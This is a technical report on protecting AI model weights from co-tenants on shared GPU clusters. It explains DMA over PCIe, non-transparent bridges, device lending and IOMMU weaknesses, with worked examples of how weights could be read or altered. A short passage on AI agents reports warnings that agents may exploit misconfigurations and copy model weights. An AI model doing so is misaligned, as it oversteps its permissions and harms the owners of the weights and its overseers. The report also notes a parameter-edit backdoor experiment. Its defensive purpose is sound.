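# Isolating model weights from co-tenants on shared accelerator clusters

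## Where model weights sit in a shared cluster and who might reach them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. Anyone who has a copy of them and a description of how the model's layers connect can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. Others keep them inside the company and offer the model through an online service, which Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) calls "closed-weight". For these developers, a stolen copy is a serious loss. Jain, Go and Mahajan point out in *CLOAKLM* (2026) that a competitor could reuse the weights, retrain them for another purpose or sell access to them at almost no further cost.

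A company that keeps its weights secret still has to load them into the machines that answer its users' requests, and it often rents those machines. They are servers joined by fast networks into clusters, and they contain accelerators, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of a model's arithmetic. Accelerators are expensive and a single customer often leaves them partly idle, so operators place several customers on the same hardware. A co-tenant is another customer, team or untrusted program that shares some of that hardware with the weights. How much a co-tenant could read or change depends on where the weights are at a given moment and which hardware it shares with them.

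### The path of one copy

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes (GB) if each weight is stored in 2 bytes. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a shift from the 4- and 8-byte numbers of scientific computing to 2-byte formats and increasingly to a 1-byte format. At 1 byte per weight, the same model would need 70 GB.

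The copy starts in storage, either on a drive inside the server or in a separate system across the network. Encryption, which is routine at this stage, protects the file on the drive and can protect it on the way to the server. However, NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* notes that software must eventually decrypt a model in system memory to process it. This memory, also called host memory, is the main working memory of the server's processor. Anyone who can read it can read the decrypted weights. The operating system may also keep a copy of a recently read file in host memory after the program has finished with it.

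The weights travel from host memory to the accelerator over PCIe, the packet-based link that connects processors, accelerators, network cards and drives inside a server. The processor tells the accelerator where the data is, and the accelerator fetches it by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes memory without the processor copying each byte. DMA makes loading 140 GB practical, but it also means that devices, as well as programs on the processor, can read host memory. Jain and colleagues describe the transfers between host and GPU as unencrypted in ordinary deployments.

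The weights are then loaded into the accelerator's own memory, which comes in two main kinds. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked in the same package as the accelerator and is the usual choice for large data-center models. GDDR, the graphics memory on workstation and cheaper server cards, sits in separate chips on the circuit board around the GPU. An ordinary deployment keeps the weights unencrypted in both kinds of memory for speed because, as Guo and Tomlinson explain, the accelerator must often reload the model's parameters for each piece of text it produces.

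This makes accelerator memory the place where the weights stay longest. According to Jain and colleagues, a serving system loads them once at startup and keeps them there, unchanged, for possibly millions of requests. Common serving software also places them in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order. Jain and colleagues argue that an attacker who obtained only the raw bytes, without the software's record of which block belongs to which layer, could still work out the layers and rebuild the model. They base this claim on earlier attacks, and they have some reason to stress the danger because they are proposing a defense that scrambles the layout. Still, the underlying point is hard to dispute, since nobody designed the memory layout to keep the weights secret.

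A 140 GB model does not fit on one accelerator with 80 GB of memory, such as NVIDIA's H100, so the serving software has to split it over at least two, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Within a server or rack, this traffic may use PCIe or NVLink, NVIDIA's faster link between GPUs. Between racks, it usually crosses a network with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's processor. Model shards, the pieces of a split model, can also travel this way. They travel in plain text unless the operator has turned on encryption for that link. A single model can therefore be readable in host memory, on PCIe, in the memory of several accelerators and on the links between them.

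### What divides one tenant from another

Operators divide a server mainly with virtual machines and containers. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one physical server and allots each its share of processor time and memory. A container, which is lighter, packages a program with the files it needs and limits what the program can see. But all the containers on a server normally share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. A flaw in the kernel can therefore expose every container on the server, whereas an attacker inside a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor. Guo and Tomlinson list breakouts from both containers and virtual machines among the threats to AI data centers, because either could give an attacker access to the host or to neighboring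 memory.

Neither tool gives a tenant the full speed of an accelerator, so operators who need it use passthrough, in which the hypervisor gives one virtual machine direct control of a physical device. Without a safeguard, the tenant could use the device to read someone else's memory by DMA. Red Hat, which sells virtualization software, explains that the hypervisor prevents this with the IOMMU, hardware that translates the addresses a device uses and blocks those the device has not been granted. The device can then reach only the memory of its own virtual machine.

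### Four ways to share

The closest form of sharing puts several programs on one accelerator. On NVIDIA GPUs the default method is time slicing, in which the programs take turns. *Berth* (2026), a paper on GPU scheduling, measured a default turn of about 2 milliseconds. The weights remain in the accelerator's memory while a co-tenant's program runs. A second method, NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), runs the programs simultaneously on different parts of the chip. It divides the computing units but not the caches or the memory control, as *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) notes. A fatal fault in one program also stops the others running at that moment. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) concludes that MPS is unsuitable for sharing among several users.

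Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), the strongest of NVIDIA's methods for dividing a chip, splits one GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own computing units, memory and path to that memory. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds* (2025) too broadly credits this kind of hardware separation with shielding tenants from side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing. The instances still share the last-level TLB, a cache of recent address translations inside the GPU, according to a study cited in the scheduler paper on managing GPU-sharing workloads. Tenants in containers also share the GPU driver, the privileged software through which programs use the chip. *PAGE404* (2026), an attack paper, assumes this setting, in which each tenant has a MIG instance and a container, and the attacker has no administrator rights. According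 to Red Hat, SR-IOV, which divides AMD's Instinct GPUs, separates the drivers more completely but adds more overhead.

In all of these cases, the co-tenant runs an ordinary program with permission to use part of a chip. The program has its own region of accelerator memory and can run any code there. The driver and the GPU's address translation separate that code from the weights.

A co-tenant with a whole accelerator in a shared server can do more, because passthrough lets it control the device from inside its virtual machine, load its own driver and start DMA transfers. It no longer shares accelerator memory with the weights, but it does share the server's processor, host memory and PCIe links, and quite possibly a direct link between the GPUs. Red Hat warns that direct GPU links form one shared fabric by default, over which GPUs belonging to different tenants can communicate. It recommends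 partitioning the fabric along tenant boundaries, for example by splitting eight GPUs into two groups of four, and making sure that the scheduling software assigns GPUs according to the split.

A bare-metal tenant rents a complete physical server, including the operating system, so there is no hypervisor to escape and no other tenant on the machine. The tenant still shares the network with others, often the storage, and sometimes the separate management network that the operator uses to control its machines. It also fully controls an RDMA network card, and Jain and colleagues name badly separated RDMA regions as one way a co-tenant could reach weights from another machine. Guo and Tomlinson observe that full access to a server through bare-metal rental makes attacks on its startup firmware feasible, and that changes to the firmware can survive a reinstalled operating system or a replaced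 drive. A hostile tenant might therefore leave altered firmware on the server for the next customer, who could be the one with the weights.

The last arrangement is a disaggregated accelerator pool, in which the accelerators sit in their own enclosures outside the servers and attach to them on demand through a fabric. The fabric manager, the software or controller that runs the fabric, decides which host connects to which accelerator. A co-tenant may hold a whole server and one or more accelerators that another tenant was using an hour earlier. Its separation from the weights depends on the fabric's settings, which change whenever the operator reassigns a device. Leftover data also matters more here. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a GPU's memory may expose remnants of one tenant's data to the next if it is not properly cleared after a task. Whether pool designs can keep hosts apart at all depends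 on how the fabric behaves.

The program with a MIG instance has the fewest privileges but is physically closest to the weights. The bare-metal tenant controls the most hardware from furthest away, so a tenant's powers do not steadily grow or shrink along this list.

### Tenants inside one company

A company with its own private cluster still has co-tenants unless it trusts every program that runs there. A downloaded library, a customer's plug-in or a script from another team may contain code that nobody responsible for the weights has read, and owning the server does not by itself protect weights in memory from that code.

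AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and writing code, make this situation common. Operators often run an agent's code in a sandbox, a restricted workspace that is usually a container or virtual machine on the same kind of hardware that serves models. Guo and Tomlinson class agents as possible "insiders", alongside employees and contractors. US agencies went further in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they advised developers in their incident practices to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and singled out the copying of model weights as a concern. An agent that runs code beside the weights should therefore count as a co-tenant, even if the same company owns the agent, the weights and the building.

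### Copying and altering

A co-tenant that reaches the weights can copy them or change them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* likewise lists weight theft separately from the sabotage of training runs.

Copying weights requires read access and a way to carry the data out, and larger models take longer to copy. Transferring 140 GB takes 140 seconds at 1 GB per second, just under four hours at 10 MB per second, and more than four years at 1 KB per second. A weakness that leaks a few bits at a time may therefore reveal something about a model without being a realistic way to steal all of it. But the attacker need not be quick. Jain and colleagues note that the weights do not change while the model is in service, so somebody who captures them in fragments can return for the rest and piece them together.

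Altering weights requires write access or a physical effect that changes memory, and the change can be very small. Help Net Security describes an experiment by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe in which changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters planted a lasting backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a chosen trigger. In a 70-billion-weight model, that would be 14 million weights, or 28 megabytes. The experiment is only loosely comparable to an attack by a co-tenant, because the researchers chose their changes carefully and tampered with the model as a supplier might, rather than altering a running copy in a neighbor's accelerator. Random changes are more likely to degrade a model than to give an attacker control over its behavior.

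A digital signature, the usual safeguard against tampering, offers little help against a co-tenant who can write to accelerator memory. Checking the signature at startup confirms that the file a company received matches the one the developer published, but the co-tenant can change the copy that the server loads into memory afterward. Protections against reading and writing therefore need separate scrutiny, because a measure that prevents one may not prevent the other.

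### The three-way trust problem

NIST's draft, published in July 2026 and open for comment until September 25, calls the resulting conflict a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Users want to keep their applications and data private. Model owners want to protect their weights from theft and sabotage. Operators have to defend the data center against malicious code that tenants bring in. Each depends on the other two and cannot easily check what they do.

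Guo and Tomlinson take the dilemma from NVIDIA. In NVIDIA's more pointed version, the model owner cannot trust the operator's operating system, hypervisor or administrators not to extract the model, and the user must worry about both the model owner and the operator. NVIDIA's proposed solution is confidential computing, which runs work in hardware-protected memory that the host's own software cannot read. NVIDIA sells the GPUs that do this, but the conflict exists regardless of its solution. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides the parties to AI inference (running a trained model) in nearly the same way in its paper on confidential inference. It adds that a company that adapts a model with its own private data may become the model owner. A tenant can then be a user, an owner of valuable weights and a possible threat to neighboring tenants.

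The draft does not say how the three should divide the work, although a law firm, in Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, reads its proposed measures as placing more of the burden on operators. That is reasonable, since only the operator can configure the switches, the IOMMU and the fabric that all the tenants share. But a cloud provider usually has little insight into how each tenant's workload behaves, according to *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds*, and the model owner cannot inspect the provider's hardware settings.

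## How direct memory access over PCIe reaches a host's memory, and another host's

PCIe was designed to connect the parts of one computer, and its basic rules still fit that purpose. A device sends an address, and the hardware returns or overwrites the data stored there. These rules do not distinguish between a buffer the device has good reason to read and adjacent memory that may hold another tenant's weights, so additional hardware has to separate them.

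### One range of addresses for memory and devices

A server's PCIe hardware forms a tree. The root complex at the top connects the processor and host memory to the PCIe links. Switches divide the links into branches, and the accelerators, network cards and drives at the ends are called endpoints. When the server starts, its software explores the tree and assigns numbers and addresses to everything it finds, a process called enumeration.

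As Markussen, Kristiansen and colleagues explain in *SmartIO* (2021), the defining feature of PCIe is that devices share one address space with host memory. During enumeration, software reads how much memory each device exposes, reserves a range of addresses for it and writes the start of that range into a base address register (BAR), of which each device has up to six. Engineers also use "BAR" for the exposed region itself. In a server with 512 GB of host memory, the lowest addresses might lead to that memory, and a range starting at 2,000 GB might lead to a GPU's memory. The processor and other devices can read either range with ordinary memory accesses. The same kind of request can therefore reach weights in host memory and weights in any GPU memory exposed through a BAR.

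Each switch port receives the combined address range of the devices below it. The switch compares a packet's address with these ranges and sends the packet down to a device or up toward the root complex.

### A read and a write, packet by packet

To load part of a model from host memory into an accelerator, the accelerator's driver first sets up a buffer, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide* describes, and passes the buffer's address to the device. The device then sends a memory-read packet containing the address, the number of bytes to fetch and its requester ID. This ID consists of the bus, device and function numbers that identify the device in the PCIe tree, and it serves as the return address for the requested data.

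Host memory addresses don't belong to any device below the switch, so the switch passes the packet up toward the root complex. (If the address belonged to a neighboring device, the switch might send the packet straight there, as a peer-to-peer transfer.) The root complex fetches the data from memory and sends it back in completion packets, which the switches route to the device using its requester ID.

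A large read takes many packets. *Understanding PCIe performance for end host networking* (Neugebauer, Antichi and colleagues, 2018) gives typical limits of 512 bytes for one read request and 256 or 512 bytes for the data in one packet. With the 256-byte limit, reading 4,096 bytes takes eight requests and sixteen completions.

A write is simpler than a read. The device puts the address and the data in the same packet, the switches route the packet by address, and the root complex stores the data. No completion comes back, so a device can change memory without receiving anything from it.

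The processor's memory management unit translates the addresses that programs use and keeps each program within its own memory. DMA requests enter through the root complex and bypass that unit, so the operating system's separation between programs does not restrict them.

### What an unrestricted device can reach

A device cannot start DMA transfers until software makes it a bus master, which allows it to send its own requests. Markussen and colleagues note that a single bit in the device's configuration controls this. The bit can prevent a device from sending requests until its driver is ready, but once it is on, it does not limit which addresses those requests may target.

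The BARs don't limit what the device can reach either, because they only set the addresses at which the processor and other devices can reach it.

The only remaining limit is the address the driver gives the device, which is just an instruction. Altered firmware on the device could substitute a different address, and so could a tenant who writes the driver. If no IOMMU translates the request, the root complex accepts any address in host memory, whether it belongs to the driver's buffer, the kernel, another virtual machine or the decrypted copy of a model. Some devices can reach fewer addresses. Markussen and colleagues mention NVIDIA GPUs that cannot send the highest 64-bit addresses. This hardware limitation is not a reliable protection, because the weights may well lie at a lower address.

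The early DMA attacks used this freedom, mostly against personal computers. Buhren, Gueron and colleagues (2016), in *Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms*, list FireWire, Thunderbolt, PCIe and PCMCIA (the card slot of older laptops) among the connections such attacks can use. An attacker with a few minutes alone at the machine plugs in a device that copies encryption keys and other secrets out of memory. They stress that the same device can also overwrite memory.

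Their own experiment tested whether writing is still dangerous when encryption makes the memory unreadable. They imitated AMD's memory encryption in software and corrupted part of a private key while the GnuPG encryption program was using it. The program then produced a faulty signature, from which they recovered the whole key. The experiment needed an unprivileged malicious program on the same machine and an unusual setting that stopped GnuPG from checking its signatures, so it was far from an everyday attack. But it shows that an attacker who can write to memory without being able to read it may still extract a secret.

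Those attackers needed physical access to the machine. In a shared server, the operator has already installed the device, and passthrough lets a tenant control it remotely.

### How long 140 GB takes

A PCIe 5.0 link carries 32 billion bits per second on each lane, in each direction, and the widest common slot has 16 lanes. Of every 130 bits, 128 carry data. The link therefore moves

32 × 16 × (128 ÷ 130) ÷ 8 ≈ 63 GB per second

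each way, and the 140 GB model from the previous section would cross it in about 2.2 seconds.

Protocol overhead takes up some of that capacity. In Neugebauer and colleagues' model of PCIe 3.0, flow control and acknowledgments use 8 to 10% of the link, and each completion adds 20 bytes to the data it carries. If the same proportions hold for PCIe 5.0, a large read with 256-byte packets runs at about 54 GB per second, and the copy takes 2.6 seconds.

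Delay matters more than packet overhead if the device handles it badly. Neugebauer and colleagues measured a round trip of about 1,000 nanoseconds for 128 bytes through a network card, and PCIe accounted for roughly 900 of them. If a 512-byte read also took 1,000 nanoseconds, a device that waited for each reply before sending the next request would take about four and a half minutes to finish the copy. Filling the link would take about 100 such reads in progress at once, so fast network cards and accelerators send many requests without waiting for replies.

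Other causes of delay depend on the server. When the IOMMU does not have a translation in its cache, it must look the address up in memory, which delays the transfer. Servers with two processors attach part of their memory to each, and a request for the more distant part has to cross the link between them. Other devices may be using the same PCIe links. If the data leaves the server through a 100-gigabit network card, sending 140 GB would take at least 11 seconds.

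Even so, all of these estimated times are short. An attacker who did not know where the weights were could copy all 512 GB of a host's memory in under ten seconds at 54 GB per second and search the copy later. Writing the 28 MB of altered weights in the backdoor comparison would take about half a millisecond if they were contiguous in memory, and longer if they were scattered. A setting that exposes memory for only a few seconds, perhaps while an operator reassigns a device, can therefore give an attacker enough time to steal all the weights.

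### Why another host is normally out of reach

A server on a PCIe fabric cannot necessarily read another server's memory, because an ordinary PCIe tree belongs to one host. Two servers that share only a rack have separate trees, and a packet from one has no route into the other.

Plugging a second host into a spare port of the first host's switch does not change this, as *Non-transparent Bridging with IDT 89HPES32NT24G2 PCI Express NTB Switch* (Kong, 2009) explains. The second host starts its own enumeration by sending configuration requests, but these can travel only down a tree, away from the root complex. The switch receives them on a downward-facing port and silently drops them, so the second host finds no devices.

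To reach another host's memory over PCIe, a host therefore needs either special hardware that connects the two PCIe trees or control of a device already in the other host's tree. The special hardware comes in two forms, which are often on the same chip.

A multi-host switch divides its ports into partitions and gives each host its own PCIe tree. An operator can move an accelerator from one partition to another without recabling. Chameleon, a research testbed, runs such a system with GigaIO's FabreX fabric. According to Chameleon's *Composable Hardware*, an accelerator anywhere on the fabric appears to its assigned server's operating system as if it were physically inside that server. One of Chameleon's sites has eight servers and eight 80 GB GPUs, and staff change the pairing on request. Markussen and colleagues point out that partitioning alone provides no path from one host's memory to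 another's, which they consider a drawback because their own system depends on such a path. The hosts still share the switch, so their separation depends on its being configured correctly.

A non-transparent bridge joins two hosts and exposes chosen windows of one host's memory to the other. The IDT switch in Kong's note can have up to eight partitions, each with a bridge function, and links these functions through a connection inside the chip that neither host can see. Kong adds that any device in one host's tree may exchange data with the other host through the bridge. A window that one host opens to another is therefore also open to the second host's accelerators and network cards.

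The number of clusters with this problem depends partly on how common multi-host PCIe switches are. Zhong, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *My CXL Pool Obviates Your PCIe Switch*, describe these switches as the only practical way at present to pool devices across hosts, but say that high cost and limited flexibility have kept them to specialized uses. They propose pooling devices more cheaply through memory that several hosts share over CXL, a newer link that runs on the same wiring as PCIe. Unmodified PCIe devices can use this shared memory for their transfers. If operators adopt this approach, DMA between hosts could become more common without multi-host PCIe switches.

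### Windows through a non-transparent bridge

The bridge appears to each host as an ordinary endpoint with BARs, but these BARs are windows into the other side's address space, with no memory of their own. When a request arrives in a window, the bridge adds the address's offset within the window to a base address on the other side and forwards the request. Regula (2004), in *Using Non-transparent Bridging in PCI Express Systems*, calls this direct address translation. Some windows use a table instead, so that different parts of one window can map to different addresses.

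The size of the bridge's window and its base address in host B determine which memory host A can reach, as an example with invented addresses shows. Host A and host B each have 512 GB of memory, and the owner of host B intends to share a 1 MB buffer at address 40 GB. The bridge presents a 1 MB window to host A at address 1,024 GB, well above host A's own memory, and maps the start of the window to 40 GB in host B. When host A reads the byte 300 KB into the window, the bridge adds 300 KB to 40 GB and sends a read for that address into host B's tree. Host B's root complex fetches the data as it would for any other device. If host A tries 1,024 GB plus 2 MB, the address falls outside the window and the bridge does not forward the request. Host A can therefore reach only that 1 MB of host B's memory through this window.

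If the window is instead 512 GB with a base of zero, it runs from 1,024 GB to 1,536 GB on host A, and an offset into it equals an address on host B. If decrypted weights lie between 200 GB and 340 GB on host B, host A can read them between 1,224 GB and 1,364 GB. The operating system may scatter the weights over many small pages, but this hardly helps host B, since the window also covers its kernel, its other programs and every virtual machine it runs. Host A can also write to all of this memory, because the windows described in the Linux kernel documentation's *NTB Drivers* allow both reading and writing.

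The wide window is a documented way to use the hardware. Regula gives almost the same example, a 512 GB window translated to address zero, to show that a bridge can cover all of another system's memory. This is practical for designers because a driver may put its buffers anywhere in memory, and a window that covers everything saves them from having to predict where. Markussen and colleagues describe an earlier system, Ladon, in which one management host maps the entire memory of every other host for its devices.

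According to PLX Technology's *Non-Transparent Bridging Using PEX 8696/80/64* (2011), the smallest window on that family of switches is 1 MB. Anyone sharing a few kilobytes therefore has to make sure that the rest of the megabyte contains nothing secret. Some bridges have a limit register that cuts a window short. Regula writes that the bridge discards writes above the limit and answers reads with a fixed value.

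It also matters which host sets the window's base address. According to the Linux kernel documentation, some hardware lets the host that shares its memory set the address, while other hardware requires that host to tell its peer which address to use and the peer to set it. In the second case, a tenant who controls the peer's kernel could set a different address, and the bridge by itself would have no basis for rejecting it. A narrow window then protects host B only if the peer cooperates, unless host B has another safeguard, such as an IOMMU that restricts what the bridge can reach.

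### Translating the requester ID

The bridge must translate the requester ID as well as the address, because each host numbers its own tree and the same ID may belong to a GPU on host A and a drive on host B. If host A's request kept its original ID, host B would send the completion to the wrong device or to none.

The bridge therefore replaces the requester ID with one that leads back to the bridge in host B's tree. When the completion returns, the bridge looks up the original ID in a table, restores it and forwards the data to the device on host A. These tables are small. The one in the adapter that Markussen and colleagues used has 32 entries, two of them reserved for processors, so each of two directly connected hosts can lend the other at most 30 devices.

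The replacement also affects security, because the request reaches host B with an ID from host B's own bridge instead of the original ID from host A's tree. Any rule on host B that depends on the requester ID can only apply to the whole bridge or, at best, to one entry in the bridge's table. Host B has to trust the bridge, and whoever configures it, to distinguish any more finely between the devices on the other side.

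### Borrowing a device from another host

The remaining route into another host's memory is through a device in that host. An attacker could alter the device's firmware, but some systems deliberately give control of the device to a different host. SmartIO, for example, lets one server lend its GPUs, drives and network cards to another. Markussen and colleagues developed it largely at Dolphin Interconnect Solutions, which makes PCIe bridge adapters.

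The borrowing host's bridge maps the borrowed device's BARs so that the borrower's processor can operate the device. A second mapping, on the lender's side, lets the device reach the borrower's memory. SmartIO then adds the device to the borrower's operating system as if it had just been plugged in, and the normal driver loads without modification. Data moves through the bridges with no software in between. The reported performance is the same as with a local device, apart from the delay of a longer PCIe path. As many as 60 servers were connected, and 30 of them used a single drive simultaneously.

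Lending a device exposes memory in both directions. The device needs a window into the borrower's memory, and SmartIO limits that window to the pages that the driver has registered for DMA. It uses the borrower's IOMMU to gather those pages into one contiguous range. If the borrower has no IOMMU, the lender has to map all of the borrower's memory.

The lender's position is worse, because software on another machine now controls a device in the lender's PCIe tree. A faulty driver on the borrower could make the device read or write the lender's memory. SmartIO can use the lender's IOMMU to prevent such accidents, but Markussen and colleagues concede that this does not sufficiently protect against a malicious driver. Software in the borrower's kernel has full access to the bridge adapter and can bypass SmartIO's restrictions.

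They place this case outside the scope of their system, arguing that a malicious kernel driver means the borrowing machine is already compromised. That reasoning works for a research group or company that owns every server in the cluster and trusts the people who run them, but not for a bare-metal tenant, who controls the kernel from the first day and may be the attacker. In that case the borrowing machine is doing what its user intends, and the damage falls on the lender, which could be holding somebody else's weights.

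Lending a device to a virtual machine is safer than lending it to a bare-metal tenant. SmartIO requires the lender's IOMMU in this case and limits the device to that virtual machine's memory. Markussen and colleagues consider this isolation as strong as ordinary passthrough. Their claim is plausible as long as the hypervisor is not compromised, because the tenant can operate the device but not the bridge. An operator lending devices to bare-metal tenants would have to keep the bridge settings where the tenant's kernel cannot reach them.

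## How the IOMMU limits what a device can read or write

With an IOMMU in place, a device sends an I/O virtual address, which the IOMMU must translate into a host memory address before the request can reach memory. If the operating system has not created a translation for that address, the request fails. Intel's IOMMU (VT-d), AMD's (AMD-Vi) and Arm's (System MMU) all work in broadly the same way, according to *Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell et al., 2019).

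### From requester ID to physical address

The IOMMU is usually part of the root complex, between the PCIe links and host memory. Modern servers have one IOMMU for each root port, the point where a branch of the PCIe tree joins the root complex (Tiemann, Eisenbarth and Weissman, *IOTLB-SC*, 2023).

When a request arrives, the IOMMU uses the request's requester ID to find the device's entry in a table in host memory. The ID has 16 bits, so the table can hold up to 65,536 entries. Each entry assigns a device to a protection domain, which is a set of address translations for one or more devices. Each domain has its own page table, which the operating system or hypervisor maintains.

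The page table maps memory in units called pages, usually 4 KB each. The lowest 12 bits of the address give a position within the page, and the IOMMU leaves them unchanged. In a 48-bit address, the other 36 bits typically form four groups of nine. Each group selects one of 512 entries in a table, and that entry gives the location of the next table. The last entry contains the address of the physical page and its permissions. This lookup, called a page-table walk, ends sooner for larger pages of 2 MB or 1 GB.

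A full walk can require several memory reads, so the IOMMU caches recent translations in the IOTLB. All devices behind one IOMMU share this cache, and Tiemann and colleagues showed that timing one device's requests can reveal something about another's activity.

The IOMMU then checks the permissions, which may allow reading, writing or both. If they allow the access, the IOMMU substitutes the physical address and forwards the request. Otherwise it blocks the request and reports a fault to the operating system.

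### One permitted request and one refused

Suppose a GPU has to fetch part of a model from a 16 KB buffer in host memory. The buffer fills four pages, which may be far apart in physical memory. The operating system maps them read-only at the GPU's I/O virtual addresses from 1 GB to 1 GB plus 16 KB, and the driver tells the GPU to start at 1 GB.

The GPU requests 512 bytes at 1 GB plus 5,000 bytes. Because a page holds 4,096 bytes, this address is 904 bytes into the second page. The IOMMU finds the GPU's domain and walks its page table, which maps the second page to 200 GB in host memory and allows reading. The IOMMU therefore forwards the request to 200 GB plus 904 bytes, and the data returns to the GPU.

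Suppose another tenant controls a network card in the same server, learns that the weights are stored at physical address 200 GB, and makes the card request that address. The IOMMU treats it as an I/O virtual address in the card's own domain, finds no mapping and blocks the read, so the card receives an error instead of data. Requesting 1 GB, the address the GPU uses, would not expose the weights either, because in the card's domain that address is either unmapped or mapped to the tenant's own memory.

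The tenant can keep guessing I/O virtual addresses. Markettos and colleagues scanned for accessible memory this way and found that most operating systems use fairly low addresses, which shortens the search. But a scan can find only pages that are already mapped for the device.

### Passthrough to a virtual machine

Passthrough relies on the same mechanism. The virtual machine's operating system numbers its memory from zero, wherever the hypervisor has placed it in host memory. If a virtual machine with 64 GB occupies host memory from 128 GB to 192 GB, the hypervisor maps the device's addresses from 0 to 64 GB onto that range. When the tenant's driver tells the device to read from 10 GB, the request goes to 138 GB. A read from 70 GB fails because that address has no mapping. The tenant cannot change this by replacing the driver or reprogramming the device, because the virtual machine cannot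 reach the memory that holds the page table.

*True IOMMU Protection from DMA Attacks* (Markuze, Morrison and Tsafrir, 2016) describes such mappings as static, since they reflect where the hypervisor put the virtual machine. With 1 GB pages, 64 entries would cover the whole machine in the example, compared with almost 17 million entries for 4 KB pages. However, the device can always reach all of the virtual machine's memory. If decrypted weights are there, every device assigned to that virtual machine can read them.

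Even when memory addresses are restricted, a tenant who controls a device could try to forge interrupts meant for the host or another virtual machine, because PCIe devices normally send interrupts by writing a value to a special address. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor stop and run a particular piece of system code. With interrupt remapping, the IOMMU checks each interrupt against a table that the hypervisor controls and delivers only those the device is allowed to send. Markuze and colleagues say that this prevents interrupt attacks with little overhead.

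### Whose memory an IOMMU protects

An IOMMU protects its host's memory, but only as well as the host's software configures it. *A Least-Privilege Memory Protection Model for Modern Hardware* (Achermann, Hossle and colleagues, 2019) separates the right to grant access to memory from the right to change a device's address map. In an ordinary operating system, the kernel holds both rights, so whoever controls the kernel can decide which memory every device in the server may reach.

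On a server divided into virtual machines, the operator controls the hypervisor and thus the IOMMU, which protects tenants from each other but not from the operator. On a bare-metal server, the tenant controls the IOMMU and can map all of memory for every device or disable translation. Doing so endangers only the tenant's own memory, but the operator cannot rely on that IOMMU to protect other hosts. They have to be protected by their own IOMMUs, the switch or the network.

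In the previous section's example, a bridge gives host A a 512 GB window into host B. When host A's processor reads through the window, it sends an ordinary processor request to a device, so host A's IOMMU does not check it. The request then enters host B's tree under the bridge's requester ID. If host B has mapped only a 1 MB buffer in the bridge's domain, its IOMMU blocks requests for anything else, even though the window covers 512 GB. If host B's IOMMU is off, host A can read the weights.

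In a network attack, by contrast, the DMA request comes from the victim's own network card. The victim's IOMMU can confine the card to certain memory, but it cannot identify which remote machine caused the card to read that memory. The card and the network have to identify the remote machine.

### When the IOMMU is off or maps everything

A server may have an IOMMU that is not turned on. Markettos and colleagues surveyed Windows, macOS, Linux and FreeBSD and found that only macOS enabled the IOMMU by default. On the other systems, either the firmware left it disabled or the operating system needed obscure settings to turn it on. Even Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.1, which had a formal security certification, did not enable it by default.

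The researchers built Thunderclap, a hardware platform, to test the IOMMU's protection while it was active. Earlier attack hardware sent requests to chosen addresses, and a working IOMMU stopped most of them. Thunderclap instead used a programmable chip to imitate a complete Intel network card. The operating system loaded its normal driver, exchanged packets with the imitation card and gave it access to memory as it would for a real one. The researchers could then see what else that memory contained.

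Windows 7, Windows 8.1 and the Home and Professional editions of Windows 10 did not use the IOMMU, so a device could read and write all of memory. Windows 10 Enterprise used it only with an optional security feature. Even then, all devices shared one set of mappings, which let them read and write almost every page outside a protected container.

Most of those pages had the same I/O virtual address as physical address, an arrangement called identity mapping. Linux can also identity-map all of memory, which administrators often call passthrough mode. The name is confusing because passing a device through to a virtual machine is supposed to confine it, while passthrough mode lets the host's own devices reach all of memory. An operator may choose this mode to avoid the overhead of changing mappings for the host's network cards and drives, and still put the devices assigned to tenants in restricted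 domains. This is reasonable if the host's devices are trustworthy. But if an attacker has altered the firmware of the host's network card, the card can read every virtual machine's memory even though the IOMMU is on.

Microsoft responded in 2018 with Kernel DMA Protection, which lets a device access only the memory allocated to it. It covered devices attached through Thunderbolt, an external connector that carries PCIe, on computers that shipped with Windows 10 version 1803 or later. Older machines needed new firmware from their manufacturer. Intel changed Linux to enable the IOMMU for Thunderbolt ports. Both changes were meant to protect laptops from hostile plug-in devices, and they did little to limit what a card inside a server could access.

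Even a correctly configured IOMMU gives no protection until it starts, and many devices can use DMA before the operating system loads. Markettos and colleagues describe an attack by Morgan that exploited this interval. The system prepared the IOMMU's page tables in ordinary memory that devices could still write to. A malicious device changed the tables just before the IOMMU began to use them, so the IOMMU enforced the attacker's mappings. Apple, and later Microsoft and its partners, blocked attacks of this kind at startup. On a rented server, a device that an earlier tenant has tampered with could be used for the same attack, so the operator needs startup firmware that blocks DMA until the IOMMU is ready.

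### Delayed invalidation

Inside a single operating system, a driver maps a buffer just before each transfer and removes the mapping afterward, so that the device loses access once it has finished. The IOTLB may still hold a copy of the mapping after the driver removes it from the page table, so the operating system must also make the IOMMU delete that copy, which is called invalidation.

Invalidation is slow. Markuze and colleagues cite about 2,000 processor cycles for a single invalidation on an Intel machine. The processor cores also share one queue for invalidation commands, so they have to take turns using it.

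In strict mode, Linux waits for the invalidation before it reuses the memory. In deferred mode, also called lazy mode, it collects old mappings and invalidates them together. The version that Markuze and colleagues studied invalidated them after 250 removals or 10 milliseconds, whichever came first. Until the invalidation, a device might still reach memory that the kernel had begun to use for something else. A network card could also change a packet after the firewall had approved it.

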